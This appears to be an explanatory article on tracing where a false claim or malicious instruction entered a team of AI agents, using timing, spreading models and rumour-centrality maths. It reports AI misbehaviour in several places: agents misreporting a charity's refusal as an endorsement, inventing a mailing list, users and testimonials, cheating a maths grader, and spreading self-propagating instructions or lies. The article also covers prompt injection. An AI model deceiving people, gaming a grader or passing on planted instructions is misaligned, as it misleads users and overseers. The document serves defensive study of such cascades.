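# Finding the source of a message cascade in multi-agent AI systems from timing

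## What does it mean to find the source of a cascade?

Source inference means working out where something that has spread through a network first entered it, usually from an incomplete record of who has it, when they got it and who was in contact with whom. Epidemiologists try to do this for diseases, and network scientists for rumours. Teams of AI agents pose the same problem, because one false claim or malicious instruction can pass from agent to agent until most of the team acts on it.

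An agent here is a language model that acts in steps, has its own instructions, and can send and receive messages or use tools such as a web browser. Teams of agents can be large. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents, each with its own virtual machine, looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects and coordinated through a shared forum. Agents influence one another through messages and through shared memories, document collections and file areas. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists all of these as routes for error. A cascade is the spread of one harmful or erroneous item from agent to agent along such routes.

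### A case from the AI Village

The AI Village is a long-running public project in which AI Digest, a research initiative, lets agents from several companies pursue open-ended goals. Tekofsky explains in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that each agent has its own computer, internet access and a place in a shared group chat. Each also keeps a memory file. According to Kozobarich in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, the agent decides what to add to this file after every 40 actions, and the file then becomes part of its next prompt. Agents retain their conclusions through this process better than the doubts that came with them.

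In late 2025 the agents had the goal of reducing global poverty. Claude Opus 4.1 built a web tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and the Claude agents e-mailed charities to promote it. Only one charity, Heifer International, answered, with separate refusals to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Tekofsky traces what happened next in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*. Opus 4.1 interpreted Heifer's refusal correctly. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed the charity had reviewed the tool. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and that this counted as "social proof". The others took up the claim. Haiku 4.5 later told people that Heifer had fully adopted the tool. Even Opus 4.1, whose memory file held both its own correct note of the refusal and Sonnet 4.5's claim, eventually wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool globally.

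### Four things that people call the source

Heifer's e-mail, the external input, prompted the false endorsement, but calling it the source is odd because the e-mail was accurate. The external input is a much better candidate in a prompt injection, where an attacker hides a harmful instruction in a web page or document that an agent will read. An investigator who names only the agent as the source leaves that page or document in place for the next reader.

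The source could also mean the agent that first took the item in or made it up. For the endorsement, that is Sonnet 4.5. Sometimes this is the only answer available, because there was no input. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes a case from earlier in 2025, when the Village agents were organising a live event. OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet 3.7 created an empty file with a fitting name, and all four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contents. When the agents believed they had lost a batch of sign-ups, an organiser told them that one of them had probably hallucinated it "and then you all recorded it to your memory" (AI Digest, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*).

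Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, call errors of this kind endogenous because they arise inside the team in normal operation, and call errors planted by an adversary exogenous. Strictly, the source of either kind of error is the agent or input through which the item first entered the system.

The earliest adopter in the log can also be an agent other than the source, because a log contains only the adoptions that someone set it up to record. In the mailing-list incident, o3 invented the list, but an investigator who could see only the agents' file areas would have found Sonnet 3.7's empty file and blamed Sonnet.

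The source can also mean the decisive step, the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposed failure attribution, a research area that looks for this step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the visible symptom may follow from an earlier error, so the decisive step need not be where the failure shows.

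The cause of the wider problem need not be where the item entered, either. The same Claude agents also promoted a puzzle game to journalists. No misread refusal was circulating then, yet within five to ten e-mails they were mostly inventing users and testimonials. Correcting Sonnet 4.5's misreading would have removed one false claim, but it might well not have made the e-mails honest.

Timing is more useful for some of these four than for others. Adoption times are evidence about which agent first took the item in. They can help identify the external input only if somebody also recorded what each agent read. They cannot settle which step was decisive, because that depends on what would have happened otherwise.

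In practice, the source a method computes can also differ from the one it defines. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026), which describes a monitoring system for agent teams, defines the origin of a cascade as the place where abnormal influence first enters the system, but computes it as the agent with the strongest outgoing influence when the cascade begins. These will often be the same agent. But if the origin is an agent that sends few messages and passed the item only to one that sends many, the computation could select a different agent.

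All of this assumes that there is one source to find. That assumption is risky with AI agents, because copies of the same model tend to do the same thing independently. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that came online together gave a branch of their code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". An observer who saw only the matching names might easily infer a cascade that never happened.

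### What counts as adoption

To time an adoption, we first have to define it. In epidemics, the equivalent event is infection, which a laboratory test can usually confirm. An agent adopts an item when it starts to treat the item as true or to act on it. Xie and colleagues count a claim as adopted if the agent's output logically implies it, or if the agent's conclusion or action would no longer hold without the claim in its context. Repeating the words is not enough, and in their experiments an explicit rejection does not count.

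A Google DeepMind experiment, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 472*, shows why that last rule matters. In the experiment, 100 agents worked on 71 mathematics problems. One of them, prover-theta, found a way to cheat the automatic grader, and within 27 minutes the trick had spread and the team had "solved" all the remaining problems. DeepMind classed 14% of the agents as users of the trick, some of them after hesitating, and 24% as whistleblowers, who refused to cheat and took actions such as alerting other agents or filing bug reports. A monitor that only searched for mentions of the trick could have flagged more opponents than users. For example, one opponent, prover-rho, announced on the public board that it had "discovered the exploit", which a careless reader could mistake for an admission of cheating.

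The adoption time is the recorded time when an agent's output or memory first shows the item. It can be later than the actual adoption, because an agent may rely on a claim for a while before it writes anything that shows that it does.

### Candidates, likelihood and posterior

Most of the theory for this kind of inference comes from research on epidemics and rumours. Tan and Yu (2023), in *Contagion Source Detection in Epidemic and Infodemic Outbreaks*, take its history back to John Snow, who mapped cholera deaths in London in 1854 and traced them to a water pump. In the terms above, Snow was looking for the external input, not the first patient. Tests on AI agents date from 2025 and 2026. Theorems about rumours on a network also apply to AI agents that meet their assumptions, but only experiments on real agents can show whether they do.

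The investigator starts with a candidate set, which contains every agent and input that the evidence has not ruled out. Each candidate's likelihood is the probability of the observed evidence if that candidate were the source. Tan and Yu illustrate the idea with a bin that holds one red ball, one white ball and a third that is either red or white. Someone draws two balls and neither is red. This would be impossible if the third ball were red and has a probability of one third if it is white, so the third ball is white. Had the draw produced exactly one red ball, the likelihood would have been two thirds on either hypothesis, and the draw would not have helped to determine the third ball's color. Evidence about the source of a cascade can likewise rule out a candidate or fail to distinguish between candidates.

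Likelihood leaves out what the investigator knew beforehand. That goes into the prior, the probability given to each candidate before looking at the evidence. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the probability that a candidate is the source given the evidence and the prior:

P(s | evidence) = P(evidence | s) × P(s) ÷ Σ P(evidence | r) × P(r)

Here s is the candidate in question, and the sum runs over every candidate r. Dividing by the sum serves only to make the posteriors add up to one.

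The prior can change which agent is identified as the source. Suppose two candidates remain, an agent that browses the open web and an agent that keeps the team's calendar. The adoption times are three times as probable if the calendar agent was the source, but the investigator gave the browsing agent a prior of 80% because it reads untrusted pages all day. Multiplying each prior by the relative likelihood gives a ratio of 0.8 × 1 to 0.2 × 3, or 0.8 to 0.6, so the browsing agent has a probability of about 57% and the calendar agent 43%. A method that picks the candidate with the highest likelihood would have chosen the calendar agent.

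Such maximum-likelihood methods dominate the rumour literature. They pick the same source as Bayes' rule when every candidate has the same prior probability. Equal priors are a natural default for strangers on a social network, but much less so for a team in which only two agents can read e-mail from outside.

The main difficulty is computing the likelihood. The investigator sees some or all of the outcome but not the order in which the item travelled, so the calculation has to add up the probabilities of every history that could have produced the evidence. Sattarov and Choi (2025), in *Detection of Rumors and Their Sources in Social Networks*, point out that the number of these histories makes the problem NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast on every network as networks grow. Much of the theory covers special cases where the sum is manageable, mostly trees.

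### The simplest spreading model

Assigning a probability to a history requires a model of how the item moves. The simplest is the susceptible–infected model. An agent that has adopted the item never drops it, and in each round it passes the item to each neighbour that has not adopted it with a fixed probability q. If q is one half, the item first crosses a given link in the first round with probability 1/2, in the second with probability 1/4, in the third with probability 1/8, and so on. In general, the average wait is 1/q rounds.

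Tan and Yu use a continuous-time version, in which each crossing takes an exponentially distributed time. This distribution is memoryless, so the expected remaining time is the same however long a crossing has already taken. If all links have the same rate, an agent with two neighbours that have adopted is therefore twice as likely to adopt next as an agent with one.

Sattarov and Choi also describe the independent-cascade model, in which a new adopter has only one round to pass the item on. A cascade can therefore die out, whereas in the susceptible–infected model everyone the item can reach eventually adopts it.

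Xie and colleagues fitted a related model, in which agents can drop a claim, to runs of language-model agents in four network layouts. The estimated probability of passing the claim on in a round ranged from 0.37 to 0.92 depending on the layout, and the rate of dropping it ranged from zero to 0.025. Assuming that agents never drop a claim is therefore a fair approximation. However, they fitted the model to average adoption over many runs, whereas finding a source requires the probability of one particular run, and a model that matches the average can still get that probability wrong.

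There is also evidence that errors can fade as agents work. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 500 experiments with chains of agents that refined one another's answers. In chains of three, the hallucination score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. They scored all the factual inconsistencies in each answer instead of following one planted claim, so the two results do not flatly contradict each other. The Village agents also gave up on the 93-person list after four days. If agents can drop an item, its source may no longer hold it by the time anyone checks.

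### What the investigator gets to see

The least informative kind of evidence is a snapshot, a record of which agents have adopted the item at one moment, without the times they adopted it. The source then has to be inferred from the shape of the affected region alone. Sattarov and Choi distinguish complete snapshots from partial ones, in which some adopters are hidden or report their state wrongly.

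A set of adoption times for some of the agents is better than that. These agents are the observers, which the rumour literature often calls sensors. The investigator may know that the other agents adopted, but not when.

A full message log, which lists every message with its sender, receiver and time, is the richest of the usual records. Xie and colleagues build their network from such logs, or from records of whose output went into whose context. In many experimental teams, agents take strict turns. The protocol that Zhang and colleagues assume has exactly one agent act at each step, so the order of events is known. Teams like those in the AI Village run concurrently on separate machines, so the recorded order depends on the machines' clocks. Even a complete message log can miss claims that spread through a shared store, since two agents can pick up the same claim from one file without exchanging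 a message.

### Five agents and three timestamps

A small example is enough to test the methods. Five agents, A to E, work on a project. The only pairs that can message each other are A and B, B and C, B and D, and D and E.

```
A --- B --- D --- E
      |
      C
```

The links form a tree, so exactly one route joins any two agents. Any message from A to E has to go through B and then D.

All five agents adopt the same false claim, which entered through exactly one of them. Before looking at any times, the investigator has no reason to suspect one agent more than another, so each has a prior probability of one fifth of being the source. Only three adoption times were recorded: E at 30 seconds, A at 40 seconds and C at 41 seconds. These are measured from an arbitrary zero, and nobody knows when the claim entered the team.

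E has the earliest timestamp. But B and D have none, and either of them may have adopted the claim before E did.

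## How do errors and malicious messages spread between agents?

Whether E's early timestamp points to E, D or B as the source depends on how quickly and reliably agents pass claims to one another. Most methods for finding a source assume that every link carries a claim with the same probability, that agents that adopt the claim never drop it, that it does not change as it spreads, and that it entered the system at one place. Experiments published in 2026 allow us to check these assumptions for language-model agents.

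### A spreading model for agents

Xie and colleagues describe a team as a directed graph. An arrow runs from one agent to another if the first agent's output goes into the second agent's context, which is all the text its model reads before writing. In a one-way pipeline, for example, the reviewer reads the engineer's work but the engineer never reads the reviewer's, so a false claim in the engineer's output cannot have come from the reviewer.

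For each agent i, the model tracks the probability s_i(t) that the agent holds the claim in round t:

```
s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) × s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × f_i(t)

f_i(t) = 1 − Π (1 − β × s_j(t))
```

Here δ is the probability that an adopter drops the claim in a given round, so the first term covers agents that already held the claim and kept it. The second term covers new adopters. The propagation probability β is the chance that one adopter's output leads a reader to adopt in the next round, and the product Π runs over every agent j whose output agent i reads. The product treats each adopter among them as a separate chance for the claim to spread to i, and one success is enough. If β is 0.37, an agent that reads one adopter has a 37% chance of adopting in the next round. The chance rises to 60% with two adopters and 84% with four.

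Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ by running teams of five agents for five rounds, 20 times in each of four layouts. The item was a random codeword, and an agent counted as an adopter once its output contained the exact codeword. The model closely matched the average share of adopters, with a mean squared error below 0.005 in every layout.

The match is less impressive than it sounds because a codeword cannot be true or false. No agent had a reason to correct it, and copying it does not count as adoption under Xie and colleagues' own definition. Once all five agents had produced the codeword, the fit also counted them as adopters for the remaining rounds, so it could not detect an agent dropping the codeword later. The near-zero dropping rates given earlier are therefore poor evidence that agents hold on to false claims.

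A bigger problem for source inference is that the fit started every simulated agent with the same probability of adoption, the average share observed after the first round. This discards the information about where the codeword entered, so a model can do well on such a test without being able to tell one source from another.

### Entry at the centre and at the edge

A second set of experiments, by Xie and colleagues, did vary where the error entered. They first tested six widely used frameworks for building agent teams, planting an outdated but plausible notice in one agent's instructions. In pipelines, the error advanced one agent at a time. In star layouts, where a manager passes messages between workers, it spread to all the workers once the manager adopted it. In group chats, where every agent reads every message, it reached the whole team in fewer than three steps. In five of the six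 frameworks, every agent ended up with the error, including in some teams with a dedicated reviewer.

In the two star frameworks, CrewAI and LangGraph, an error that started with the manager reached 100% of the team. An error that started with a worker reached 15.9% of the team on average in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph.

An investigator can use such numbers to estimate the source without any timestamps. Suppose a LangGraph team of one manager and three workers has fully adopted a false claim, and each of the four was equally likely beforehand to be the source. Full adoption was practically certain if the manager was the source, but had a probability of at most 9.7% if a worker was, because a higher probability would have pushed the average above 9.7%. Assuming the three workers are alike, Bayes' rule gives a probability of at least 77% that the manager was the source.

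Xie and colleagues also derive a heuristic for whether a claim will grow in the early rounds: β × ρ(A) must exceed δ. The spectral radius ρ(A) measures how strongly a network feeds a signal back into itself. The heuristic fails for pipelines. A one-way chain has no feedback, so its spectral radius is zero and the heuristic predicts that the claim will fade, but in their own chain experiment the codeword reached 92% of the agents.

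### Does every link carry the item equally well?

The estimates of β suggest that it varies with the layout, since the highest (0.92) came from the chain and the lowest (0.37) from the network where every agent reads every other agent. Perhaps an agent that reads four messages gives each less weight. Whatever the reason, an investigator cannot measure β in one layout and reuse it in another.

The way a claim is presented matters even more. When Xie and colleagues inserted a bare false claim into teams built with AutoGen, it appeared in at most 5% of the final outputs. Presenting it more persuasively raised this to at least 95%. Spread can also differ between teams with the same layout. LangGraph and CrewAI both used a star layout, but the persuasive versions reached nearly every final output in LangGraph and only 32% to 52% in CrewAI.

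An item may also lose force as it gets further from its source. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mind Viruses*, using ideas and goals that lead the agents that adopt them to pass them on. Their "virus chain" consists of short meetings between two agents, after which each agent forgets the conversation and keeps only its own files. The first agent starts with the item in its instructions and meets several fresh agents in parallel. The agents it infects then meet more fresh agents, and so on. The total number of meetings stays the same at every hop so that the experiment doesn't grow exponentially. They estimate the transmission probability at each hop as the share of fresh agents that become infected.

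A language model read the conversations and the changed files to judge which agents were infected. An agent counted as infected only if its files reflected the item's content and contained directions that would probably lead it to spread the item later. If the item called for a particular action, the agent also had to have carried it out. This is stricter than adoption as defined earlier, because an agent that believes an item but is unlikely to spread it does not count.

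For the items that called for an action, the infection rate dipped at the second hop and then stayed roughly constant. This is the best evidence so far for a constant transmission probability in agents. However, the researchers had selected these items because they could spread over two hops, and in the main experiments all the agents in a chain ran on the same model.

Agents also differed greatly in how often they passed the item on. Most infected agents (88%) stored it in a file that loads into their instructions at every start, and they passed it on in 55% of their meetings. The other 12% stored it elsewhere and passed it on in only 17% of their meetings. When they didn't pass it on, it was usually because they never brought it up. A method that gives both kinds of agent the same β would overestimate how likely the second kind is to be the source of a large cascade.

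Differences between models are larger still. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was completely immune. Even when it was the first agent in the chain, it deleted the item from its own instructions and warned its partner. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A short warning about self-spreading ideas made otherwise susceptible agents almost immune. Immune agents help an investigator who knows about them, because they block routes. If B had been immune in the five-agent example, nothing could have travelled between A and E, and a claim held by both would have had to enter at two points.

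Some links also take longer than others. In experiments by Jamshidi and colleagues, agents took an average of 5.2 seconds per answer when running on GPT-5.3 and 15.1 seconds on LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. In the five-agent example, E adopted ten seconds before A, and a difference in model speed alone could produce that gap.

### Hearing a claim from several agents

The product in Xie and colleagues' model assumes that each adopter makes a separate attempt, but they did not measure the effect of repetition on its own. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) measured that effect in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*. They found that an agent's likelihood of adopting a claim follows an S-shaped curve as more of its peers endorse it. Endorsements have little effect below a threshold, but around the threshold a few more make adoption much more likely. The threshold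 depends on the claim's plausibility, the apparent reliability of its source and the agent's disposition.

Adoption in a larger population may also follow an S-shaped curve, although the paper that measured it concluded otherwise. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) analysed 10,323 cascades on MoltBook, a social network for AI agents, and concluded that further exposures raise the probability of adoption by less and less. But its regression models the logarithm of the odds of adoption, not the probability. If the exposure variable is a plain count, the coefficients give adoption probabilities of about 1% after one exposure, 9% after ten and 22% after twenty. Each of the first several exposures then adds more than the one before, and the curve flattens only later. The MoltBook data are also observational, and a post that appeals to agents will be both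 widely seen and widely adopted even if repetition has no effect.

If thresholds are common, they undermine more than the value of β. In the five-agent tree, A can hear only from B, so if A needed two endorsing peers before adopting, it could never have got the claim from its teammates. Thresholds also make the propagation tree, which links each adopter to the agent it got the item from, hard to define. When an agent adopts an item only after a third endorsement, the item came from all three endorsers.

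A more basic objection is that beliefs come in degrees. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) uses the Friedkin–Johnsen model from social science, in which an agent's belief in each round is a weighted average of its initial belief, its current belief and its neighbours' beliefs. Agents can differ in how stubborn they are and how much they trust each neighbour. Abedini and colleagues report that the model closely matches the behaviour of agents from several language-model families, in both star-shaped and fully connected teams. Xie and colleagues report a close match for a very different model, so a good fit to the overall course of a cascade evidently does not show how individual agents adopt a belief.

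When beliefs are graded, an agent's adoption time depends on the threshold the investigator chooses, so that choice can change which agent appears to have adopted first. Suppose agents X and Y listen only to a third agent, which is fully convinced and has a belief of 1. X starts with a belief of 0.4 and closes a tenth of its remaining gap to 1 in each round, while Y starts at 0 and closes half of its gap. If adoption means a belief above 0.3, X has adopted before the first round and Y adopts in round 1. If it means a belief above 0.6, Y adopts in round 2 and X in round 4.

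### Items that fade

Jamshidi and colleagues provide the main evidence that errors disappear as agents pass them on. They tested 500 chains of agents, half with two agents and half with three, on questions covering ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each later agent received the original question and all earlier answers. They split every answer into single claims and scored each claim by comparing it with reference facts and by asking a language model to judge it.

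The 0.15 fall in the hallucination score over chains of three may not be caused by passing the answer on. The average scores for the three models match the averages for the positions in the chain, which implies that GPT-5.3 always came first and LLaMA always came third. The score may therefore have fallen because LLaMA makes fewer errors. A separate test used six different orders. When GPT-5.3 came last, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, compared with about 0.418 when it came first. Refinement therefore does seem to reduce errors, but by 0.08 to 0.09 instead of 0.15.

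They also followed individual claims from one answer to the next. The later agent corrected 35% of them, weakened 19% and left out 11%. 21% remained errors and 7% became worse. The rest included true claims that the later agent had damaged. If these rates applied to a single false claim in a working team, it would be wrong to assume that agents who adopt the claim keep it permanently.

They probably do not apply to every claim. An agent can check a statement about photosynthesis against what its model learned in training, but it cannot check what a charity wrote in an e-mail that only one teammate has read. The agents in these chains were also told to improve an answer, whereas agents in a project mostly build on what they receive. Banerjee and Moghaddas found that once a group of agents has reached a consensus, removing it is far harder than establishing it. It is therefore reasonable to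 assume that agents adopt a claim permanently when they cannot check it and most of the team already accepts it, but not when the claim is easy to check.

Adopters can also lose an item because another agent intervenes. When Papadopoulos and colleagues paired infected agents with agents that had received the warning, the warned agent often persuaded the infected one to rewrite its own instructions. An investigator who later looked only at the infected agent's current files would find no trace of the infection, except perhaps a note about the recovery.

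### Items that change

To see whether items stay the same as they spread, Papadopoulos and colleagues passed ideologies, such as concern for the welfare of AI systems or the supremacy of one country, along chains of up to ten hops. They counted an agent as infected if its files contained anything it was likely to pass on, even if the original ideology was gone. To measure the ideology separately, they asked the agent questions designed to bring it out and had a language model score the answers from 0 to 2.

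Some items kept their content over many hops. For others, the score fell but the infection rate did not. An argument for AI rights became a general practice among agents of recording one another's existence. A claim that agents depend on American civilisation became a remark about their processor type and operating system. The agents reworded the messages, mixed them with their existing instructions and shifted them towards something they accepted more readily.

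Mutation makes adoption times harder to measure because an investigator must choose which wording to search the logs for. Searching for the first appearance of an altered version, such as the remark about processors, leads to the agent that changed the item, several hops after the source. Searching for the original wording makes the cascade appear to die out early. The codeword experiments of Xie and colleagues had this second problem because they did not count a codeword with even one altered character as an adoption.

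Changes also make simple text matching unreliable within a single discussion. Jamshidi and colleagues had to pair claims by similarity of meaning, and they counted a claim as deleted if it had no close match in the next answer, so some of the 11% of claims counted as deleted may have survived in a form the matching missed.

### When the source has left

An item can persist after the agent that introduced it is gone. Yan, Yue and colleagues studied this in *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), using 120 short stories in which characters move an object from place to place. Five agents each see only part of the events and must work out together where the object ended up. Their combined observations are enough to determine the answer. The agents first share their testimony, then discuss it for three rounds, and each votes privately on the location at every stage.

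Every story ran twice for each of three models, once with five honest agents and once with a key witness that lied. With honest agents, a majority of the four agents other than the key witness found the right location in 72.5% of runs. With one liar, that fell to 14.2%. About 85% of the eventual difference was present once the agents had read one another's testimony, before the discussion started. They all read it at the same stage, so in a team like this many adoption times would be tied.

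Yan and colleagues then repeated the stories on GPT-5.5 with a key witness that gave testimony and left before the discussion. The four remaining agents reached a correct majority in 93 of the 120 runs when the witness had said nothing of substance, but in only 37 when it had lied. In the last round of the runs where it had lied, 273 honest agents still cited the false testimony, and 197 endorsed the location it gave.

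The set of candidate sources must therefore include agents that are no longer active. If someone started recording messages in the second round of these discussions, the log would contain only messages from honest agents repeating the claim. Picking the agent with the strongest outgoing influence, as CASPIAN does, would then select the wrong one.

In the same experiments, Yan and colleagues measured how many steps separated agents from the testimony they relied on. A direct reference to the testimony counted as one step, a reference to a message citing it as two, and so on. In the runs where the liar stayed, agents that relied only on the false testimony were one step from it in the first round and an average of 2.66 steps in the third. For agents that relied only on the second witness's true testimony, the third-round average was 1.33 steps. The false claim reached agents mostly through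 other agents' messages, whereas they tended to cite the true one directly.

By the third round, 57.6% of the agents studied had taken up both testimonies, and fewer than 45% of those agents voted for the truth. A model of one claim spreading among agents that have heard nothing else does not fit this case, because whether an agent adopts the false claim depends partly on a competing claim from a different source.

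Xie, Papadopoulos, Yan and their colleagues all planted the item at one place, so their experiments can hardly test the assumption of a single source or show how often cascades in real teams start at several. In a third of the stories, even the planted falsehood has no clear point of entry. The liar took a true report that another agent had sent it earlier and claimed that the report had arrived after the object's last move. Someone who traced the wrong location back through the messages would end up at an honest agent whose report was correct when it was sent.

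## What does the shape of the spread reveal without any clock?

Sometimes an investigator has no usable adoption times. The agents may hold a false claim in their memory files with no record of when they wrote it, or they may all have adopted it in the same round. The investigator then has only a snapshot of which agents hold the claim and a map of who can message whom.

If an item spreads at a similar pace in all directions, its source should be near the middle of the adopters. Shah and Zaman (2010), in *Rumors in a Network*, turned this intuition into a formula, and much of the later work on snapshots builds on it. None of the theorems and simulations in this section involved AI agents, so applying them to agents is an extrapolation.

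### Counting the possible orders

Without the three timestamps, we can still count the orders in which the five agents could have adopted the claim. If E was the source, the claim had to go to D, then to B, and then to A and C in either order, which makes two possible orders. If B was the source, the only restriction is that D adopted the claim before E, which allows 12 orders. Shah and Zaman call this count a candidate's rumour centrality.

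To calculate it, picture the tree hanging from candidate v. Every agent u then heads a subtree, which consists of u and all the agents that the claim can reach only through u. Call the size of this subtree T(u). An agent has to adopt before everyone else in its subtree. If we shuffle all n agents at random, u comes first in its subtree with probability 1/T(u), and on a tree these events are independent. The number of possible orders is therefore

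```
R(v) = n! / Π T(u)
```

where the product runs over all n agents, including v itself. For the five agents, n! is 120.

| Candidate | Subtree sizes of A, B, C, D, E | Product | R | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1, 5, 1, 2, 1 | 10 | 12 | 43% |
| D | 1, 3, 1, 5, 1 | 15 | 8 | 29% |
| A | 5, 4, 1, 2, 1 | 40 | 3 | 11% |
| C | 1, 4, 5, 2, 1 | 40 | 3 | 11% |
| E | 1, 3, 1, 4, 5 | 60 | 2 | 7% |

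The last column gives each candidate's share of the 28 orders. E, which has the earliest recorded time, comes last.

Counting orders gives the right posterior only if all the orders are equally probable. Shah and Zaman use the continuous-time susceptible–infected model with the same rate on every link. Because the waiting times are memoryless, each link from an adopter to a non-adopter is equally likely to be the next to carry the item. The probability of an order is the product, over all steps, of one divided by the number of such links at that step.

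In a regular tree, every agent has the same number of contacts, d. A new adopter closes the link that brought it the item and opens d − 1 others, so after k adoptions there are d + (k − 1)(d − 2) open links, regardless of which agents have adopted. Every possible order of adoption therefore has the same probability. With three contacts per agent, that probability is 1/3 × 1/4 × 1/5 × 1/6, or 1/360, so B, with 12 possible orders, has a likelihood of 12/360. On a regular tree, the maximum-likelihood rule is therefore to choose the candidate with the highest rumour centrality, called the rumour centre.

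The 43% for B assumes that the five agents belong to a larger network in which each agent has three contacts, and that their seven outside contacts have not adopted the claim. But the team in the example has no outside contacts. In a closed team where adopters never drop a claim, every source eventually leads to full adoption, so all five candidates have the same likelihood and keep their prior of one fifth. An investigator who had a clock and knew how long the claim had been spreading could do a little better, because a claim that starts in the middle fills the team faster.

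### Computing it for a large network

If we calculated every subtree size separately for each candidate, the number of steps would grow with the square of the number of agents. Shah and Zaman avoid this with a message-passing algorithm, in which neighbouring points of the tree pass numbers to each other. These messages are unrelated to the ones the agents write.

The algorithm hangs the tree from an arbitrary agent and works upwards from the outermost agents. At each agent it adds up the size of the subtree and multiplies together all the subtree sizes within it. At the top, these numbers give the first rumour centrality. The algorithm then works back down. Moving the root from an agent v to its neighbour u changes only two subtree sizes, so

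```
R(u) = R(v) × T(u) / (n − T(u))
```

where T(u) is the size of u's subtree when the tree hangs from v. Starting from B's value of 12, this gives 12 × 2/3 = 8 for D and 12 × 1/4 = 3 for A. From D it gives 8 × 1/4 = 2 for E. The work grows only in proportion to the number of agents. (Jin and Wu (2021), in *Schemes of Propagation Models and Source Estimators for Rumor Source Detection*, state that the problem is #P-complete, a class of very hard counting problems, even on trees. That is true of counting orders in general, but not on trees.)

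By the same equation, moving towards a branch raises the rumour centrality only if that branch contains more than half of the adopters. The rumour centre is therefore an agent with no branch containing more than half of the adopters, and a tree has at most two such agents. As Tan and Yu note, the rumour centre is also the distance centre, the agent with the smallest total distance to all the adopters.

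### How often is the best guess right?

On a long line, the rumour centre is almost never the source. It is the midpoint of the line, so it is the source only if the item has travelled equally far in both directions. Shah and Zaman proved that the chance of this shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the time the item has been spreading.

If every agent has three or more contacts, the chance of identifying the source stays above zero however large the cascade becomes. Shah and Zaman showed that this chance tends to 1/4 for three contacts and never exceeds 1/2 for any larger number, as long as the item has reached at least two agents. The upper limit is 1/2 because, once the source has passed the item to a second agent, the two have equally many open links and no later event can distinguish them.

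The same researchers later found the exact limit for every degree. Shah and Zaman (2011), in *Finding Rumor Sources on Random Trees*, give the chance of a correct guess in a very large cascade as

```
α(d) = 1 − d × p(d)
```

in a slightly rearranged form. Here p(d) is the probability that a given branch of the source ends up with more than half of the adopters. The guess fails if any of the d branches does so, and two branches cannot both do so, which is why the probabilities simply add up. The share of a branch follows a beta distribution with parameters 1/(d − 2) and (d − 1)/(d − 2). For three contacts, p is 1/4 and the chance of a correct guess is 1 − 3/4 = 1/4. For four contacts it is about 27%, and as the number of contacts grows it approaches 1 − ln 2, or 30.7%. The real ceiling for large cascades is thus well below one half.

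The source is easier to find in small cascades. In a cascade of five adopters on a tree where each agent has three contacts, the rumour centre has a 40% chance of being the source, calculated by going through every possible cascade of that size.

When the guess is wrong, it also tends to be another early adopter. If each agent has three contacts, Shah and Zaman's formula for the chance that the rumour centre is the kth adopter simplifies to k/2^(k+1). The first and second adopters each have a 25% chance of being the rumour centre, the third has 19% and the fourth 12.5%. In 81% of large cascades, the rumour centre is one of the first four adopters. It is therefore a good place to start reading the agents' files, although it is a poor basis for blaming one agent.

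Shah and Zaman proved that the guess is almost always right on trees where the number of agents at a given distance grows like a power of the distance instead of exponentially, if the source has at least three branches of similar enough size. The random variation in each branch's size then becomes negligible compared with the size itself, so no branch gets more than half of the adopters.

They also showed that, on expanding trees, the chance of a correct guess stays above zero for a very broad class of waiting-time distributions, provided the times on all links come from the same distribution. Agents can easily violate this condition. If one side of a team runs on a faster model, the item will spread further on that side and pull the rumour centre towards it.

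### Managers and other hubs

Agents in a team rarely have the same number of contacts. Suppose a manager exchanges messages with nine workers, who cannot message each other, and that the manager and three of the workers have adopted a claim. The rumour centrality is 6 for the manager and 2 for each of the three workers, which would give posterior probabilities of being the source of 50% for the manager and about 17% for each of the three.

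With equal priors, the correct posterior is 10% for the manager and 30% for each of the three affected workers. If the manager was the source, the first three workers to adopt could have been any of 84 equally likely trios, so the likelihood is 1/84. If one of the three workers was the source, the manager had to come next, followed by one of 28 equally likely pairs of workers, so the likelihood is 1/28. The manager's prior was also 10%, so the snapshot only moves probability from the six unaffected workers to the three affected ones.

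Rumour centrality goes wrong because it treats a worker with a single contact as if it had many. It counts a worker's passing the claim to only one agent as evidence that the worker adopted late, even though the worker had nobody else to tell. Shah and Zaman's correction multiplies R(v) by the probability of a typical order, a breadth-first one in which the agents closest to v adopt first. This gives 6 × 1/9 × 1/8 × 1/7 = 1/84 for the manager and 2 × 1 × 1/8 × 1/7 = 1/28 for a worker. Both values are exact because all the orders from a given source are equally probable in a star. On most irregular trees the correction is only an approximation.

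Without a correction, the estimate can end up arbitrarily far from the source. Khim and Loh (2015), in *Confidence Sets for the Source of a Diffusion in Regular Trees*, considered two infinite regular trees, one with more contacts per node than the other, joined by a single link. The item starts in the sparser tree, but as the cascade grows, most of it comes to lie in the denser tree, which can pull the estimate farther and farther from the source. Similarly, if a false claim started in a small team and one member posted it to a large network of agents, the centre of the adopters could lie in the large network. To correct for this, Khim and Loh look for the centre of each part separately and keep candidates from both.

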